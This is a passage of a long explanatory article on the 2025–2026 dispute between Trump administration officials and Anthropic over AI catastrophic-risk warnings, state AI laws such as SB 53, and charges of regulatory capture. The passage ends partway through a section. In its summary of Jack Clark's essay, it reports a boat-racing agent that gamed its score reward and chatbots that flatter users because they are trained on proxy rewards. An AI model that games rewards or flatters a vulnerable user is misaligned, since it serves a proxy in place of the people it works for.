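# The political costs of warning about catastrophic AI risk under the second Trump administration

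## The officials, the companies and the policy turn of 2025

Catastrophic-risk warnings are public statements that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause mass death, a loss of human control or comparable harm. They are distinct from complaints about biased answers, lost jobs or ordinary product faults, although the same people often raise both. Many of the best-known warnings come from the heads of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It is unusual for a business to say this about its own product, and it invites suspicion about motives. After Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, members of his administration voiced that suspicion openly. They accused some developers, Anthropic above all, of spreading fear to bring about regulatory capture, in which rules meant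 to serve the public come to serve the regulated firms, for instance by shutting out smaller rivals. Anthropic's leaders reply that the dangers are real and that they feel obliged to speak about them.

### Washington in 2023

Two years earlier such warnings had found a friendly audience in Congress. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that government intervention would be critical and proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful systems, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chair, thanked him and said he hoped the rest of the industry would follow the example OpenAI and IBM had set by coming, as Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing shows. Senators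 from both parties favoured a federal AI agency, including the Republican Lindsey Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Two weeks after the hearing, several hundred scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority". Meta's leaders did not sign, but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among those who did.

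### From the repeal to the AI Action Plan

President Biden acted on part of this concern in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. The order set safety, security and civil-rights requirements for AI (AI Law Wiki, *Executive Order 14179*) and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety testing to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, and told his advisers to identify any action under Biden's order that might obstruct the new policy (The National Law Review, *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*, 2025). The new order's stated purpose is American leadership and AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Trump administration, *Executive Order 14179*, 2025). In a fact sheet that IEU Monitoring (2025) reproduced,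 the White House called Biden's order "dangerous" and objected to its "onerous and unnecessary government control" over AI development.

Vice President JD Vance gave the fuller argument at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. Britain had hosted the first of these summits in 2023 under the title of AI safety, but Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity". He said nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) summarises his four priorities: keep American AI the world's gold standard, avoid excessive regulation, remove ideological bias from AI, and make the technology serve American workers. The priority on bias led in July to an order on "woke AI", the administration's term for models whose answers it considers slanted by progressive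 ideology.

Vance argued that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents", and he promised laws that would keep large and small developers on a level playing field (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He pointed to the European Union's data-protection law, under which small firms face heavy compliance costs or the risk of large fines, while very large firms can absorb the expense. Some small firms block European users as a result. Later in the speech, he said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent (lmmx, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, 2025).

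The question about motives is fair, but answering it doesn't settle whether the danger exists, because an incumbent can profit from a rule that the public also needs. Vance named no AI company, and the industry fear he directly rebuked was that AI would replace workers. He acknowledged that safety concerns still mattered but insisted that the focus should be on opportunity.

Sympathisers thought the correction was overdue. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based". It also warned that if heavy regulation cripples Western technology firms, autocratic governments will fill the gap, and values such as free speech and privacy will suffer along with market share. On this view, public alarm is a hazard because it produces laws that let China take the lead.

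The White House published its AI Action Plan, which Trump had ordered in January, on 23 July 2025. Most of the plan concerned faster innovation, new data centres and power supply, and the export of American AI. It also recommended keeping federal AI money away from states with AI rules the administration considered burdensome. Yet it recommended that the government test frontier models for national-security risks and invest in biosecurity, so the administration had not dismissed the possibility of severe harm from AI. It disagreed with the companies about how likely such harm is, how forcefully people should talk about it, and what law should follow.

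### The people

David Sacks did more than any other official to turn this policy into a dispute with particular companies. A former PayPal executive, he co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and invested in Airbnb, SpaceX and Facebook. He was Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until May 2026 and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He spent much of his career backing start-ups and regularly complains that AI rules harm them. In August 2025 he publicly rejected the "doomer" narrative and argued that humans remain in control of the technology, Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*. "Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who expects AI to end in disaster. Sacks worked alongside Sriram Krishnan, a former partner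 at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz whom Trump chose as senior White House policy adviser on AI, and Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser.

The most important Anthropic figures here are Amodei, its chief executive, and Jack Clark, a co-founder who ran its policy work in 2025. Clark joined OpenAI in 2016 and left to start Anthropic in 2021 with Amodei and other former colleagues, partly because they feared OpenAI had drifted from its original commitment to safety, according to PYMNTS. By September 2025 investors valued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at $183 billion, so Vance's word "incumbent" fits.

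Amodei rejects the label "doomer", which Sacks and others attach to him. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes a July 2025 interview in which he said the label made him "very angry". He traced his sense of urgency about AI's benefits to the death of his father in 2006 from an illness that became far more curable within a few years. He said he warns about the risks "because we can have such a good world if we get everything right", and he called the claim that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense". He was answering critics in industry. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, accused him of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", meaning against freely available models. Nvidia had a commercial stake, since Anthropic was then urging strong controls on chip exports. The accusation of capture was thus circulating among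 rival companies before the White House aimed it at Anthropic by name in October.

### The state-law moratorium

The two camps first clashed over legislation in the summer of 2025. Congress had passed no general AI law, and the states had begun to write their own. In May, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, floated the state-law moratorium, a proposal to bar states from enforcing those laws for ten years. Some prominent technology leaders welcomed the idea, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Nashville station WPLN. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American firms in their competition with China. Republicans attached the measure to the "One Big Beautiful Bill", Trump's large tax and spending package. The Senate committee's version of 5 June made $500 million of new broadband money conditional on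 the ten-year pause, as Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* explains. Sacks, Kratsios and much of the industry backed the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes it as the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta.

Amodei opposed the moratorium in *The New York Times* that June. He granted that the motives were "understandable", The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reports, because the ban was meant to prevent inconsistent state laws. But he called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" because AI systems could change the world fundamentally within two years, and "in 10 years, all bets are off". Without a federal plan, he argued, a moratorium would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. He asked Congress and the White House to write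 a federal transparency standard instead, according to Quartz. Anthropic has said that such a standard should apply to Anthropic too.

The moratorium had far more powerful opponents than Anthropic. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led a majority of Republican governors in a letter against it, and parents whose children had died after online harms lobbied senators to remove it. Cruz tried to save it by negotiating a shorter, five-year pause with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but the deal collapsed on 30 June. That evening, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025), Blackburn joined the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 at about half past four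 the next morning, according to *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) by EPIC, a privacy group that had campaigned for deletion. Trump signed the rest of the bill on 4 July.

In the reported arguments, governors defended the powers of their states, and parents wanted companies held accountable for harm to children. These arguments do not support treating the vote as a verdict on catastrophic risk, despite its margin. There is also no evidence that Amodei's article persuaded any senator. But Anthropic had publicly fought a measure that the White House's technology advisers wanted, and the measure had lost. The administration returned to state laws later in the year.

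### The four triggers

By the autumn of 2025, Anthropic's warnings, lobbying, contract terms and partisan ties had each given officials a reason to be displeased with the company. Any penalty might have been a response to one of these or to several.

Warnings are statements about catastrophic risk, while lobbying is an attempt to shape law. Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium and then for SB 53, the 2025 California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols. Contract terms are the conditions a supplier attaches to its product. Anthropic kept its own restrictions on how its customers in the defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude, while the Pentagon came to insist on an "all lawful uses" term, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose without further restrictions from the supplier.

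Anthropic's partisan ties are mostly hires and remarks. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* (Crouse, 2025) summarises a September 2025 *Wall Street Journal* profile, which reported that Amodei had called Trump a "feudal warlord" before the 2024 election and that Anthropic had hired three officials from the Biden administration. Amodei also missed a White House dinner for technology executives that month, but this is weak evidence of partisanship because Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not attend either. Amodei told the newspaper that Anthropic's aims had nothing to do with "woke" politics or opposition to it.

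The differences matter legally. In First Amendment law, retaliation is a government penalty imposed because of protected speech. The Constitution protects warnings, lobbying and political association. A government buyer that turns down a supplier because it dislikes the terms of sale is ordinarily just choosing what to buy. Officials therefore have reason to describe a penalty as a dispute over terms, and the company has reason to describe it as punishment for speech, whatever the truth in a given case.

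In practice the triggers overlap. In his June article, Amodei both warned about how fast AI was advancing and lobbied against a named provision. The Journal's sources said that Sacks took the Biden-era hires as a sign that Anthropic would not go along with his policy agenda. What *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) calls a "cold war" became public in October, when Sacks replied to a post by Clark. The reply, quoted in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), combined warnings and lobbying in one charge, accusing the company of "fear-mongering" and of responsibility for a "state regulatory frenzy".

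Altman and Hassabis signed the same extinction statement as Amodei, but neither OpenAI nor Google became the administration's main target in 2025. This is evidence against the theory that a warning is enough to bring a penalty. However, Fortune (2025) observed that by May 2025 Altman was asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", a long way from the licensing agency he had proposed in 2023. OpenAI therefore differed from Anthropic in both its current tone and its lobbying, and either could explain a difference in how the administration treated them.

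## The October 2025 dispute between Jack Clark and David Sacks

Sacks attacked a post containing the text of a talk that Clark gave in early October 2025 at The Curve, an AI safety conference in Berkeley, California. Clark sent the written version, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), to readers of his newsletter, Import AI, on 13 October. Over the next eight days, a second White House adviser, two billionaires who had once worked with Sacks at PayPal, and finally Amodei joined the argument.

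### Clark's essay

Clark began with a childhood memory of taking the shapes in his dark bedroom for creatures that wanted to hurt him. When he turned on the light, he found clothes on a chair, a bookshelf or a lampshade. With AI, he argued, people turn on the light and the creatures are still there. He called today's systems "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He said some people, whom he did not name, were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is only a tool.

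Clark's evidence for this image came from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic had launched in September. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and known risks. Clark said this one showed a jump in signs of situational awareness, meaning behaviour in which a model acts as though it knows that it is an AI model. He compared this to a hammer factory where one day a hammer comes off the line and says that it is a hammer. He wrote that the pile of clothes was beginning to move and that he was sure it was "coming to life".

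Taken alone, that line sounds like a claim that AI is conscious. Clark rejected this reading in a preamble he wrote after the audience asked him about it. He explained that his feelings and policy ideas do not depend on whether a system is self-aware or only acting as if it were, because either way its makers cannot fully explain or predict what is going on inside it. This is a better argument than the one about the creature, but news reports mostly quoted the passage about the creature.

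Clark used an experiment that he and Amodei described at OpenAI in December 2016 to show how a system can go wrong without malice. They had trained a program to play a boat-racing video game by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a program for good results, and had used the game score as the reward. The program found a place in the middle of the course where it could drive through a high-score barrel, bounce off some walls, catch fire and come round to hit the barrel again. It did this endlessly and never finished the race. The designers wanted the program to win, but they had rewarded a high score, which usually but not always goes with winning.

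Clark thinks chatbots have the same flaw as the boat, because their training rewards something that only correlates with being helpful. His example was a friend who has manic episodes and says he will go to work in Antarctica or sell everything he owns. Clark tells the friend to get some sleep and see how he feels the next day, while a chatbot might congratulate him. Clark said there was no difference between the boat and the chatbot, which is an exaggeration because a chatbot's training draws on far more human judgement than a game score does. But developers have not solved the problem they share.

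Clark was also afraid because he could see AI systems starting to design their successors. A few years earlier, he wrote, AI had been useless for AI development, and later it sped programmers up a little. By October 2025 it was improving "bits of the next AI" with growing autonomy. He said this was not yet self-improving AI, but he speculated that a system that helps design its successor, and is increasingly self-aware, will eventually think for itself about how it would like to be designed. He conceded that no system does this today and said only that he could not rule it out. This speculation is the weakest step in the essay, because it relies on the self-awareness that his preamble had set aside.

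Clark nonetheless described himself as a technology optimist, by which he mainly meant that he thinks people can build artificial general intelligence and that it may arrive soon. He defined pessimists as people who think it is impossible. He was also optimistic that developers could get AI to work with and for people, though he said success was not certain.

The last part of the essay is about policy. Clark described a relative of his wife, a schoolteacher in Detroit, who had a nightmare about being stuck in traffic behind a robot car that would not move. He guessed that many people now have such dreams, and he asked his colleagues to spend less time arguing for their own scenarios and more time listening to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders. He also invited the public to make demands of companies like his own. He said people worried about jobs should force AI companies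 to share economic data, and people worried about mental health and child safety should force them to monitor their platforms for harm and share what they find. To people worried about misaligned systems, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended, he said, "Force us to publish details on this."

All of these are disclosure requirements. Clark did not propose a licence, a new agency or a limit on what companies may build. He also named no bill, and had little need to, since California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed SB 53 about two weeks earlier with Anthropic's support.

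A critic could read one passage as a plan to alarm the public and then legislate. Clark said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things," predicted that some crisis would surely come, and wanted policy ideas and a transparency regime to be ready when it did. He also thought the best hope was to tell far more people what worried insiders. The surrounding paragraphs count against this reading, because Clark wanted insiders to hear people's own worries before settling on a policy. But Clark had himself connected fear with regulation, so Sacks did not have to invent the link.

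### Sacks's two posts

Sacks replied on X on Tuesday 14 October, and Bloomberg had reported the post by early afternoon in Washington. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

To establish his claim about a strategy, Sacks would have to show that Anthropic raises fears in order to win rules that hurt its rivals. His claim about a frenzy would require evidence that states would have done much less without the company. Clark's essay cannot settle either claim because it does not discuss state law or start-ups. On the second claim, Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found little evidence that Anthropic alone had caused states to act.

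Clark's essay prompted Sacks's post, but much of the grievance behind it came from the summer's fight over the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) described the quarrel as being as much about state rules as federal ones.

Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, wrote that he was in the audience for Clark's speech at The Curve and that it felt like a genuine account of a technologist's reservations about his own products. He added that a sophisticated strategy would probably not involve making an enemy of the federal government. Albergotti, drawing on years of weighing corporate claims, also concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the two sides disagree about the nature of the technology. He also quoted the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but calls the company hypocritical.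 Shapira thinks that when a safety-minded company builds AI, it makes it seem acceptable for everyone else to do so.

These impressions are evidence against the charge of "fear-mongering" if it means that Clark was pretending. They are weaker evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, because people who sincerely believe in a danger can still favour rules that suit them.

Clark's reply was mild. According to Gizmodo, he said on X that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and the importance of a federal standard, and that he would love to work with the administration. He told Bloomberg that the attack was "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and had set out its view with facts where it differed slightly. He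 found it "very bizarre" that other companies were not doing the same.

Clark then defended SB 53 in terms that a pro-business official might accept. He said Anthropic backed the state law only because Congress had not acted, and would prefer one federal standard. He argued that AI should carry labels, as food, medicine and aircraft do. The comparison is less reassuring than he made it sound, because medicines and aircraft also need government approval before anyone can sell them, and Sacks's supporters fear that labels are only the start. Clark's answer was that openness now would help to avoid the kind of "reactive, restrictive" regulation that befell the nuclear industry. The passage about a crisis in his essay rests on the same reasoning, that modest rules in place before an accident may prevent harsh ones afterwards.

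On 15 October the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee published *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025). Sacks replied on 16 October that "nothing could be further from the truth", noting that the White House had approved Anthropic's Claude app for government use only a couple of months earlier. He said it was Anthropic's own strategy "to position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration" (Axios, *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*, 2025). He also told the company not to "whine to the media" about being a target when officials had only expressed a policy disagreement (CryptoRank). His examples of Anthropic's opposition included Amodei's comparison of Trump to a "feudal warlord" and Amodei's endorsement of Kamala Harris in the 2024 election.

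The first post was about warnings and lobbying, and the second, two days later, relied on partisan ties. The reported remarks did not address contract terms, which the press had already covered. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* cited a Semafor report that Anthropic had refused requests from federal law enforcement to use its AI for purposes such as domestic surveillance.

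Sacks had a reasonable defence at this point. The government was still buying from Anthropic, and officials are free to say that a company is wrong. His posts might still count as jawboning, which is informal government pressure on private parties to change what they say or carry. An accusation puts more pressure on a company when it comes from the president's chief adviser on its industry. But the reported posts contain no threat, and Sacks did not ask Anthropic to withdraw anything.

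### Krishnan, Hoffman and Musk

Krishnan, Sacks's White House colleague, shared one of Sacks's posts that week and extended the criticism from one company to the AI safety lobby and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many followers in AI safety. According to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025), he wrote that both had traditionally allied themselves with the left and were angry at losing influence. He also accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to "sneak in" national laws through its influence in California.

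The point about California has some merit, because most of the leading American developers have their headquarters there, so a state law that binds them affects AI everywhere. Zeff reports that Krishnan also urged safety groups to talk to people who use, sell and adopt AI in their homes and organisations. Clark had ended his talk with similar advice, although he expected the public to raise anxieties, while Krishnan seems to have expected enthusiasm.

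The nonprofit groups were more nervous than Anthropic. Many of the leaders Zeff contacted would speak only anonymously, to protect their groups from retaliation. This might be an early sign of a chilling effect, in which people withhold lawful speech for fear of a penalty. But the fear may have come from OpenAI as well as Sacks. In the same week Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended sending subpoenas (legal orders for documents or testimony) to nonprofits that had criticised the company. OpenAI had subpoenaed seven groups and asked one of them, Encode, for its communications about SB 53. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a safety nonprofit that received no subpoena, accused OpenAI of trying to silence its critics. His only comment about Sacks was that the adviser was probably concerned that the safety movement was growing. The anonymity requests therefore show that advocates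 were frightened that week, but not how much of their fear was of the government.

Anthropic's most prominent defender was Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and major Democratic donor, who called the company "one of the good guys" on 20 October. He said Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were trying to deploy AI thoughtfully and safely. He said other labs clearly disregarded safety and mentioned bots that "sometimes go full-fascist", an apparent jab at Musk's xAI.

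Hoffman disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic through his venture firm, Greylock, and he had also been an early investor in OpenAI and still held shares, according to CNBC's *Anthropic CEO disputes Trump AI czar David Sacks’ claims* (2025). Sacks ignored the Anthropic investment and attacked Hoffman's politics. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes him calling Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump" (lawfare is the use of lawsuits as a political weapon). Sacks wrote that this was "all we needed to know" about Anthropic, and Musk added "Indeed." Hoffman told Sacks that Sacks had evidently not read the post.

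In the same exchange, Sacks redefined the dispute, writing that the real issue was Anthropic's agenda to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California". SB 53 was the only California measure in the dispute, and the passages that CNBC and 404 Media quote do not explain how a rule about safety protocols would make chatbots more progressive. But the "Woke AI" label shifted the argument to a subject on which the White House already had an executive order.

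Both sides also faced questions about their own interests. Axios asked whether Sacks could fairly accuse anyone of regulatory capture when he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley investment circles, and whether Anthropic could fairly preach "appropriate fear" while raising and spending billions to advance AI. 404 Media noted that many of the industry's critics would agree with Sacks that talk of dangerous AI makes AI companies look more valuable. But it found the argument less compelling coming from Sacks and Musk, who it said had found a better way to shape regulation by working for the president.

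### Amodei's statement of 21 October

Amodei published his answer on Tuesday morning, the day after the exchange with Hoffman. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote of "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about Anthropic's policies and addressed them one by one, without mentioning Sacks, Clark or the essay.

In the first paragraph of his statement, Amodei strongly agreed with Vice President Vance's recent remarks that people should maximise helpful uses of AI, such as medical breakthroughs, and minimise harmful ones. In the last, he quoted Vance's view that AI is probably both good and bad and said it "perfectly captures our view". By siding with the vice president, Amodei could disagree with the president's AI adviser without appearing to oppose the president. But almost anybody could accept Vance's remark, since it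 leaves open the points in dispute, which were how likely serious harm is and what the law should do about it.

The next part reads like an answer to the word "foe". Amodei listed Anthropic's work for the government:

- In July the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, had awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth $200 million to build prototypes for national security.
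- Anthropic was offering Claude across the federal government for $1, through an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing.
- Claude was running on classified networks through partners such as the data company Palantir, and at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

These facts were strong evidence against the charge of hostility. They also supported Sacks's defence, because a government that was punishing Anthropic would have been unlikely to make such deals. But they date from before the quarrel, so they show only how things stood when it began. Amodei did not mention the limits on surveillance that had annoyed law enforcement agencies.

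Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had publicly praised Trump's AI Action Plan and supported the president's efforts to expand energy supply. Responding to people who had noticed his absence from White House gatherings, he said he had attended a summit on AI and energy in Pennsylvania, where he had a good conversation with Trump, and that two Anthropic executives had attended White House events on health care and education. On the hiring of Biden officials, he said that every major AI company recruits from both parties and that Anthropic's advisory council includes senior former Trump officials. He did not mention his support for Harris or his "feudal warlord" remark, which were harder to answer.

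He did not change his position on legislation. He described the moratorium as "a single proposed amendment" that Anthropic and many other organisations had respectfully opposed, and he pointed to the Senate's vote. He still wanted a national standard but wrote that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

Amodei defended SB 53 by pointing out that it exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He said Anthropic had supported the exemption and had proposed an early version of it. 404 Media took him to mean that Anthropic withheld its support until the exemption was added, but he did not write that. He also wrote that tens of thousands of start-ups use Anthropic's models, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". That is a good answer for start-ups that buy Claude, but it doesn't address those that hope to train competing models, which are the kind of firm a capture strategy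 would target.

Amodei's most pointed passage addressed the argument that state rules would help China. At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference that month, Nolan reports, Sacks had called China the only country with the talent, resources and expertise to beat the United States in AI. Amodei agreed that there was a race, but wrote that the real risk of losing it came from selling China American chips it cannot make for itself, rather than from one state law that binds only the largest companies. He cited Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley for the view that such sales would help the Chinese Communist Party. He also said that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to restrict sales of its services to companies under Chinese control, and that this had cost it significant revenue.

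This was clever because it presented the administration's critics on chip exports as tougher on China than the administration. It was less convincing as a reply to Sacks. Both dangers could be real, and Sacks had complained about a patchwork of state laws, but Amodei defended only one. He also did not explain what would stop other states from passing less careful laws than California's, beyond repeating that Congress should act.

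In the final part, he addressed the charge of political bias, citing studies by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, and by Stanford researchers. He then promised that Anthropic would remain "honest and straightforward" because the stakes were too great to do otherwise.

Reporters differed over the tone of Amodei's statement. 404 Media wrote that he "directly grovels to Trump" and thought he wanted to calm investors. Axios judged that Anthropic was keeping to its longstanding positions but that the public quarrel was pushing it into damage control. The text supports Axios's reading. Amodei withdrew no policy and did not apologise, but he wrote at length about where the two sides agreed and very little about the danger that had started the argument.

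### Counting the words

The word counts below are a rough check on that impression. They cover the running text of both documents, including Clark's preamble and the words Amodei quotes from Vance, but not titles, summary lines or section headings. The fear row counts "fear", "afraid", "frightened" and "scary" in any form. The control row counts "control" and its compounds, as the plainest marker of loss of control. The China row counts "China", "Chinese" and "PRC" (People's Republic of China). The last row counts "lead" or "leadership" where it refers to the US position in AI. The essay is roughly twice as long as the statement, so equal counts would mean that Amodei used a word at about twice the rate.

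| Words counted | Clark, 13 October | Amodei, 21 October |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 8 | 0 |
| Control | 0 | 2 |
| China | 0 | 5 |
| American lead or leadership | 0 | 4 |

Counting the headings would widen the gap, because Clark put "fear" in his title and Amodei put "leadership" in his. Counting "worried", "anxious" and "anxieties" as fear words would widen it too, since Clark's total would rise to 16 and Amodei's would stay at zero. All five of Amodei's references to China are in the one paragraph about chips.

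The counts in the control row are misleading. Clark never used the word, but loss of control is a theme throughout his essay, as in his images of a boat that will not finish the race and a creature that people must learn to tame. Amodei used the word twice, once for companies under Chinese control and once to admit that developers are "never fully in control of their outputs". That admission is close to Clark's statement that Anthropic is growing "extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand". But Clark was giving a reason to be afraid, while Amodei, eight days later, was excusing the politically slanted answers that a chatbot sometimes gives.

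When Anthropic answered the White House, its chief executive, Amodei, described AI mainly as a national contest, as the administration does, and left out the language of fear that his co-founder Clark had just used. This does not show that the White House made Anthropic change its language. Clark was speaking for himself about how he felt, to people who already worried about AI, while Amodei was writing for a company to correct the record, with officials and customers among his readers. Most chief executives would leave "afraid" out of such a document even if no official had ever criticised them.

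Amodei's views on chip exports and regulation also predated the dispute. He spent the summer arguing for tighter controls on chip exports. In September, before Clark gave his talk, he spoke in Washington in favour of the administration's relaxed approach to regulation, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*. A fair test of whether the pressure changed what people said would compare one speaker's statements to similar audiences before and after October 2025.

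## The charge of regulatory capture, and how well it fits

In October, Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear and of wanting rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Clark's sincerity is relevant to the first claim but has little bearing on the second, which depends on how companies profit from regulation and what rules Anthropic has sought. The rules it requested grew much tougher between 2025 and 2026, and the charge fits the later ones better.

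### Stigler, Yandle and the tests for capture

The economist George Stigler published the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971, though he never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. He argued that because the state can forbid, compel, tax and pay, it is a potential resource or threat to every industry, and companies will try to use its powers. Established firms have particular reason to want limits on entry, since a cash subsidy soon draws in newcomers who share it. Politicians supply these limits because a few firms gain a great deal and reward them with votes and money, while each customer loses too little to fight them. Stigler concluded that as a rule regulation "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

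Later economists narrowed the claim. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the milder version Sam Peltzman defends, in which even a rule that does good on balance can reduce competition, and can favour big companies without being designed to. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, requires proof that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to close.

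Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists*, written in 1983 when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explains how a commercial interest can align with a moral cause. The title refers to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers profit from it because the legal shops close. A politician can quote the Baptists in public and accept help from the bootleggers. The two groups need not meet, and the Baptists can be sincere, so evidence of sincerity doesn't rule out a commercial benefit. In the usual version different people play the two parts, but Sacks in effect accuses Anthropic of playing both.

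Both theories make capture easy to allege, because almost every rule helps somebody. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss proposed a stricter standard in a 2014 book on preventing capture. Their standard requires an accuser to say what the public interest requires, show that the rule moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

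AI policy specialists mostly worry about the opposite kind of capture from the one Sacks describes. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 of them for a 2024 paper, and they chiefly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stresses some goals at the expense of others. Sacks could argue that the last of these fears supports his charge, since catastrophic risk might crowd out other concerns. But no regulation or weak regulation is what Microsoft and Meta would have gained from the state-law moratorium.

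### The charge in four steps

Laid out as an argument, the charge runs like this:

1. Warnings about catastrophic risk make the public and lawmakers want rules.
2. Those rules impose costs that are much the same for every company, whatever its size.
3. Such fixed costs favour large companies over small ones.
4. Anthropic issues its warnings for that reason.

Only the last step is an accusation. The others could all be true of an honest company.

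In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic helped to pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. The Decoder notes that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 publicly, while OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it". This split fits poorly with regulatory capture as a theory about what an industry wants, though a single firm can also use the law against its rivals.

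It is less clear that the warnings themselves caused this, or that a company can steer the demand they create. Frightened voters may ask for something other than a disclosure law. The investor Gavin Baker, whose quarrel with Amodei opened the August 2026 debate, argues that Amodei's warnings have fuelled opposition to the data centres Anthropic needs. A company that deliberately alarmed the public to win its help would be taking a large risk with its own business.

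### What SB 53 costs, and whom

SB 53 regulates companies that develop AI models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts it with SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed and would also have regulated suppliers of computing power and auditors. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such a model with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of its risk assessments. A developer with less revenue is exempt from these duties but must still publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

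The table works through the fixed-cost argument using two assumed compliance bills, $1 million and $10 million a year, chosen for easy arithmetic. Anthropic appears twice because it grew so fast. Amodei put its annualized revenue at $7 billion in October 2025, and Bloomberg's sources put it at $65 billion the following August, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026).

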